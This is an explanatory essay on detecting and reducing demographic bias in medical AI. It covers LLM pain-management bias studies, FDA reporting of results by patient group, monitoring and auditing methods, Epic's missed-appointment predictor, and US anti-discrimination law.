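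Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, also try to locate and reduce the discrimination. Their tool, Remi, changes the protected attribute along with anything that depends on it, then learns simple rules describing where the decision changes. In one example, a hiring program was not given applicants' ethnicity, but ethnicity affected the rank of their college. Remi found 2,250 changed decisions among 30,000 simulated applicants, and using its rules to intercept unfair decisions reduced the number to two. The reduction was 40% to 70% for neural networks. The hiring example was easier because its code stated exactly how ethnicity affected college rank, and nobody has such exact knowledge about patients.

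### Tests of medical language models

Language models, which answer questions in ordinary text, are well suited to this method. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that nobody can observe how a doctor would have treated the same patient with a different race or sex, but a tester can give a model two cases that are identical except for that detail. If the diagnosis changes, the test shows that the demographic detail caused the change, but it doesn't show why.

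Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to rate patients' pain and decide whether to give opioids. They used 50 published cases written by a clinician and six they drafted with an AI model. They presented each case with every combination of four races and two sexes. They either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name and, in the published cases, pronouns. They collected 58,080 responses and compared those for each version of a case with those for the version about a White man.

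None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter point on a 0-to-10 scale. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied within individual configurations, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man. The opioid results were less precise. For 9 of 238 comparisons of whether the model offered an opioid, the data could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points.

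Young and Matthews also measured how often models changed their answers when nothing about the patient had changed. When the case stated race and sex, one model, Ministral 3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17% of pairs of identical questions and 19% of pairs that differed only in the patient's identity. A tester who saw only the 19% could easily have mistaken it for bias. The choice of names caused a similar problem. When only the name indicated the patient's race and sex, another model, Gemma 3, gave White men a slightly lower average pain rating than every other group, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker.

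The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. The White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. For each of the six drafted cases, Llama 3.2 gave the same pain rating regardless of the patient's identity. On the published cases, however, it matched the clinician's answer in only 5% of responses, usually because it chose the higher dose. Young and Matthews warn that a different dose is not necessarily worse care. Still, a model can perform equally badly for every group, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats accuracy and stability across demographic groups as separate things to test.

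Other studies have found substantial bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that such cues changed three models' recommendations for 705 dental X-rays. Young and Matthews tested a narrow task with a single form of prompt and did not register their analysis in advance, so a hospital should not assume that the same models are unbiased in triage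 or psychiatry.

### How often developers publish results by group

Most developers of medical AI devices do not publish performance results for separate patient groups. For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues screened 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2021 and 2025. Of the 519 they analysed, 130 (25%) contained evidence about fairness, usually a comparison of performance between groups. The share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

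These percentages are probably too high, because Salih and colleagues had already excluded the other 586 summaries after finding no relevant evidence in them. The 130 summaries are about 12% of all 1,105.

Research on radiology AI has found similar gaps in reporting. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that 77 of 545 validation studies (14%) reported both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's performance for that group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with published performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

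Many summaries do not even describe the patients in the test. Of 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 43.5% had a summary that gave patients' sex, and only 15.5% had one that gave their race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Without these details, readers cannot check whether the sample was representative or whether the device worked equally well for every group.

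There has probably been some progress. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a bias assessment for only 8.7% of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, though its criteria differ from those of Salih and colleagues. Manufacturers may also have run tests that they reported only in confidential submissions to the FDA. A hospital choosing a device cannot read those submissions, so for most devices it would have to ask the manufacturer or test the device on its own patients.

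## Monitoring and auditing an algorithm in use

Hoffman and Podgurski want hospitals to deploy a medical algorithm only after all stakeholder groups have carefully evaluated the test results. Developers and users should keep evaluating its reliability, safety and fairness for as long as anyone uses it. These checks can be fairly light between changes to the algorithm; for example, experts could review the records of randomly sampled uses. After a change, the evaluation should be as rigorous as it was before the first release. Developers should also give users a way to report discrimination and other problems.

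If nobody can repair an algorithm, hospitals should abandon it or use it selectively, in a way that avoids harming protected groups. Selective use can be unfair too. A hospital that stops using a cancer detector on a group for which it works badly will misdiagnose fewer patients in that group, but only other patients will benefit from the detector.

Developers are mainly responsible for fixing a biased algorithm, since a hospital usually cannot change one it bought. Hospitals and clinicians should ask vendors how they guard against bias, learn what data the algorithm was built on, check its effects on protected groups, and intervene as soon as they see discrimination. They may be legally responsible for discriminatory results even if a vendor built the algorithm. They can also see things the vendor can't, such as a change in the hospital's mix of patients.

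The article makes developers and users jointly responsible for monitoring, so it is unclear which should supply the experts for the random reviews. A footnote quotes the law professor Nicholson Price, who considers hospitals "ill suited" to judge the accuracy of opaque algorithms. Price thinks hospitals could at least check the developer's expertise and whether independent outsiders have validated the algorithm.

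### What random review can detect

Suppose an algorithm goes wrong in 5% of its uses in one patient group. If experts review $n$ randomly chosen uses from that group, their chance of seeing at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

or about 95% for 60 cases. If the group makes up 10% of all uses and the experts sample from everyone, they need about 600 cases for the same chance, because only about 60 of them will come from the group. Stratified sampling avoids most of this extra work.

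But an error does not show that the algorithm is unfair. If it makes errors in 5% of uses in one group and 2% in another, experts who review 60 cases from each will see about three errors in the first group and one in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 590 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

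Random review can also be slow. If doctors use the algorithm 1,000 times a month for patients in the group and experts check ten of those uses each month, the experts will need six months to review 60 cases. By then the algorithm will have made about 300 errors.

These calculations assume that experts can recognise errors in the cases they review. But a missed cancer may not appear in the patient's record until much later, and some unfairness can't be seen in any single case. Someone reviewing one patient's score from the care management algorithm would probably have found nothing wrong, because the bias only emerged when researchers compared many Black and White patients with the same scores. Random review therefore seems better at finding malfunctions than disparities, unless someone also adds up the results for each group.

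User reports may reveal rare problems that a sample misses, but patients often don't know that an algorithm affected their care. A developer may also be reluctant to publicise complaints about its own product. Hospitals can now also report AI errors to ECRI, an outside nonprofit that works on patient safety, according to Taylor (2026) in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*.

### Testing again after a change

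Regression testing means retesting software after a change. When the software is a learning algorithm, comparing only overall results can hide a decline in one group. Suppose developers retrain a cancer detector and test it on 1,000 cancer patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 92% in group A and falls from 80% to 70% in group B. Overall sensitivity still rises from 89% to 89.8%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would release the new version as an improvement.

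Full retesting is also difficult for algorithms that keep learning in use. If every update counts as a change, developers would have to retest the algorithm on a large, representative sample of patients after each one. Hoffman and Podgurski don't say how large a change has to be to require retesting. The FDA has since adopted a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but still has to do the testing.

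A hospital can also change how it uses an algorithm's output without changing the code. The article allows lighter checks only between changes "to the algorithm or its usage", but it requires full retesting only when the algorithm itself changes. Its example of missed appointments suggests that a new use may need as much scrutiny as a changed algorithm.

### Epic's missed-appointment predictor

Epic, a major vendor of health records software, supplied the appointment tool as part of its records system. Hoffman and Podgurski take the case from a 2020 article by Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina.

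Because the tool counted earlier missed appointments, its scores correlated with socioeconomic status. Poor patients were therefore more likely to be double-booked and, when they did arrive, to receive rushed care however complex their health problems were. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* describes a possible vicious circle, in which double-booked patients miss more appointments and clinics then double-book them more often. Hoffman and Podgurski give no figures for how many patients this harmed.

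Experts removed the personal attributes from the inputs but kept the history of health care use and information about the appointments. This reduced the discriminatory impact without eliminating it. A patient's history can still include the missed appointments that had linked the scores to poverty. In the other remedy, users replaced double-booking with reminders and outreach.

Later evidence supports the change of use. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University and MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, combined predictions of missed appointments with personal outreach to patients at risk. Case Western Reserve University (2023) reported that attendance improved, especially among Black patients. TechTarget reported that Black patients who received phone calls had a no-show rate 36% lower than those who did not, and that staff offered telehealth or transport to people who had trouble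 travelling. The clinic has continued to use Epic's model.

The predictions themselves may be poor. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted about 14% fewer missed appointments for Black patients than occurred.

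Whether that underestimate hurts Black patients depends on how the clinic uses the score. If staff phone everyone above a certain score, they will call too few Black patients, and Agovi and colleagues warn that outreach could miss some racial and ethnic groups. If staff instead double-book the slots of high-scoring patients, the same error will keep some Black patients out of double-booked slots.

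Even accurate predictions can lead to unfair schedules. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) separates predicting who will miss an appointment from assigning slots. Scheduling software usually minimises a combination of patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime. Because Black patients in the United States have missed appointments more often, largely for reasons connected with poverty, the resulting schedule tends to give them the slots with the longest waits.

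Removing inputs that correlate with race reduces this disparity but usually makes the predictions worse. Shanklin and colleagues propose changing the scheduling step instead, for example by requiring that Black and other patients have the same chance of a long wait. They report that one of their four approaches eliminated the disparity with accuracy comparable to the best existing systems. But that approach uses patients' race, which may raise legal questions. A clinic that switches to reminders avoids this problem but loses the efficiency double-booking was meant to provide.

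### Who should audit, and what should they see?

Hoffman and Podgurski write that auditing can help detect fairness problems, but they do not describe an audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020), describes an internal audit for companies that build AI. The auditors define the scope, map the system and the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on the results before release. Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report, so a later reviewer can see what the company knew and why it made its choices. Hoffman and Podgurski do not ask developers to keep such a record of their monitoring.

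Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2022) adapt the idea to medicine in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*. Their auditor considers how the algorithm could fail in a particular clinical task and what would happen to the patient, then looks for those failures. One method is to look for features that the algorithm's errors share. This could reveal a group nobody had thought to name in advance, such as the non-native speakers whom the speech tool misdiagnosed. The method is closer than the 2020 article's random review to Podgurski's earlier work on grouping similar program runs. Liu and colleagues make users and developers jointly responsible for auditing, as Hoffman and Podgurski do for monitoring.

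Internal auditors can inspect training data and design decisions that a company would rarely show outsiders, but they work for that company. An outside auditor is more independent but may see very little. With only the scores and patients' records, a hospital could discover that Epic's predictions correlated with poverty. To find out why, it would also need to know the inputs, and to find a fault like the one in the care management algorithm, it would need to know what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict (the label). An outside auditor with a legal or contractual right to inspect the inputs, the label and the test results is probably best.

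In their 2020 article, Hoffman and Podgurski don't say who should do the auditing. They report the criticism that the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to consult independent auditors only "if reasonably possible" and would not require them to publish their assessments. They ask that future bills address such criticisms as far as possible. Their 2008 plan for health records was more definite, with a regulator and local oversight committees. The 2020 article also doesn't specify how many cases experts should review, how large a gap between groups requires action, or who can order a hospital to stop using an algorithm.

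Other proposals are often vague about audits too. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, found that 16 of 19 frameworks for governing health care AI emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Only two of the national frameworks suggested regular audits and reporting for this purpose.

### How many hospitals check their algorithms?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report checking at least some of it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an annual national survey of hospitals for the federal government. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records system. Of those, the following shares reported each kind of check:

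| Check | Some models or more, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Some models or more, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Most of the remaining hospitals did not know whether they had made these checks. In 2024, 21% did not know whether they had checked for bias, so only about 5% said they had checked none of their models for it.

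Reports of this survey can seem to conflict because they use different columns of its results. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study of the 2023 data by Paige Nong and colleagues, which found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are close to the shares that checked all or most of their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, states that in 2024 only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after launch. That figure leaves out the roughly 20% of hospitals that monitored some of their models.

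The true rates of useful checking may be lower than any of these figures. About half the hospitals responded in 2024, and usually one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. The published figures do not show what each hospital counted as a check for bias, which could have ranged from measuring sensitivity in every patient group to glancing at a vendor's summary.

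Hospitals also seem to check administrative tools too little. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals predicting risks for inpatients were more likely to evaluate their models locally than those using AI for billing or outpatient follow-up. They suggest that hospitals may mistakenly consider administrative uses less risky. Epic's predictor was an administrative tool. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI for scheduling rose from 51% to 67% in a year.

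More recent evidence also suggests that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they can test it. Pennic's *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (2026) describes a report that found 93% of health systems had deployed AI, but fewer than half had dedicated data environments for testing it. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *New research* (2026), the same report found significant gaps in validation and in measuring success.

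### Can poorer hospitals afford it?

One objection to giving hospitals these duties is that many can't carry them out. Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems, or built their own models. Poorer and rural hospitals more often buy models designed for patients who may be very different from their own. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers suggested that hospitals may skip evaluation for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, and the absence of any financial incentive.

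Random review adds to the burden on small hospitals, because the number of cases that experts must review depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the hospital's size. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 60 cases from each of five groups takes 75 hours per algorithm, whether the hospital has 20 beds or 1,000. A hospital with 20 beds may not see 60 suitable patients from a small group in a year.

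Some hospitals with poor patients do test the algorithms they use. The Texas health system where Agovi and colleagues tested Epic's model is a safety-net provider, which treats many people who cannot pay, and 43% of the patients in the study paid for themselves or relied on charity care. But the system has its own epidemiology research centre, which few small hospitals can afford. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems and a checklist to use before buying AI.

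Small hospitals could also pool their results. A vendor whose model runs in more than a hundred health systems could collect 60 cases from a small patient group far more quickly than any single system could, and could spread the cost over all its customers. This is a good reason for developers to do most of the statistical work and for hospitals to monitor how their staff use the output. Hospitals would still need a way to verify what the vendor told them.

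### The legal duties behind the checks

Hoffman and Podgurski did not expect developers and hospitals to do all this voluntarily. They wanted fairness requirements in the FDA's oversight of AI, a right for patients to sue over disparate impact, and an algorithmic accountability act that would make some of the checks compulsory.

The 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and fix what they found. It would not have covered many health care providers, so Hoffman and Podgurski wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to have authority over all of them. The bill failed. Its sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress had not passed any of them by the end of 2025.

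The FDA has moved somewhat closer to what they wanted. In January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI devices evaluate performance in relevant patient groups and plan for monitoring after release. But draft guidance does not bind manufacturers, and the FDA does not review many algorithms that hospitals use, such as scheduling tools.

The federal government has become less likely to support private discrimination suits. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars several kinds of discrimination in health care. Hoffman and Podgurski wrote that patients could rarely sue under either law for unintentional discrimination, known as disparate impact, and asked Congress to amend one of the two to allow such suits. Under their proposal, hospitals could still defend an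 algorithm that improved treatment decisions. But in April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

Patients can still sue for intentional discrimination, which can include deliberate indifference. They have to show that the hospital actually knew about the discrimination and could have corrected it but did not. This gives hospitals a reason to act on what monitoring finds, but it may also discourage them from monitoring, since a hospital that does not monitor its algorithm is less likely to know about discrimination.

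In 2024, HHS issued a rule under Section 1557 that comes closest to the duty Hoffman and Podgurski wanted. It prohibits hospitals and other covered providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. From May 2025, providers also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Hoffman and Podgurski criticise one such tool, a heart failure score that adds three points for patients identified as "nonblack" and so rates Black patients as less likely to die.

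This duty would probably not have covered either of the article's main examples. The care management algorithm did not use race. A provider could still break the general prohibition by using the algorithm, but nothing would have required anyone to look for a violation. In its explanation of the rule, HHS lists patient scheduling among the uses that fall outside it, which would exclude Epic's predictor.

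Hospitals may also get less information from vendors. Another HHS rule required developers of certified health records software to give users details for judging AI tools, but in December 2025 HHS proposed to drop that requirement. In November 2026, Runquist still described federal requirements as being narrowed, and offered sample contract clauses that hospitals could use to demand transparency from vendors.
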